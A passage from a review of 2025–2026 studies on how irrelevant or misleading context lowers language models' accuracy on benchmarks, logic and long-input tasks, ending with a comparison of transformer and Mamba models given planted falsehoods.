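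More natural distractors did more harm in *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which tested models from 2025. The distractors were a random document, an unrelated chat history, or a text that a language model had written to mislead on the question being asked.

| Model and test | No distractor | Random document | Unrelated chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
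| Gemini 2.5 Pro, BBQ | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 60.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 78.2% | 75.3% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, BBQ | 93.0% | 85.0% | 88.0% | 74.4% |

Gemini's score fell by 4 points with a random document. It fell to 60.5% with misleading text, according to Lee and colleagues' table, but they cite that score as proof that random text can undermine a model's safety training.

Both studies tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on GPQA. Its accuracy fell by 2.1 points with made-up words in the input, 2.9 with a random document, and 12.3 with an unrelated chat. A chat history may reduce accuracy more because the model has learned to treat earlier turns as relevant to the next one.

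Irrelevant text can also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a long irrelevant input lowered the scores of four reasoning models by 9% to 15% on short-answer olympiad problems. It also reports up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average for the same problems, so part of the loss may come from stopping too early.

Results on logic problems vary by model. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label conclusions true, false or unknown, and added up to 20 rules that shared terms with the original rules but could not change any label. Accuracy fell as they added more of these rules, though less for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), Gemma 3 27B made no errors on four-step deductions with 128 irrelevant rules, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64.

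In very long inputs, the effect can be hard to detect. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tested reasoning about real-world graphs in inputs of 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the change was not statistically significant. Whether the filler was essays, code or Wikipedia text made no clear difference.

Training on distractors reduces the accuracy loss, as it did for recurrent networks. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that training with strong distractors improved arithmetic reasoning even on problems unlike those in training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that documents without the answer lowered an 80-billion-parameter model's scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%, and that training on questions with irrelevant documents cut the loss to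 10%. The test was harsh because the prompt began with four worked examples whose documents supported their answers, implying that the next document would too.

### Transformers and state-space models

*From Architecture to Output* (2026) compares attention models with Mamba models of the same size, trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. Each model answered factual questions after reading a text with a planted falsehood. The attention models almost always repeated the falsehood, even when they had answered correctly without the text. The Mamba models often kept their original answer, and more often as the text grew longer.

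The Mamba models could read the planted line when asked about it, but they may have read it less reliably when it conflicted with something they had learned in training. Ignoring the text also helps only when the text is wrong, so a model that relies on its training instead would do badly with a document that corrects an outdated fact.

The comparison therefore used false statements rather than irrelevant ones, and there seems to be no equally well-matched language test with neutral filler. For images, the transformer did better than Mamba in the pixel experiment by Wang and colleagues described earlier.
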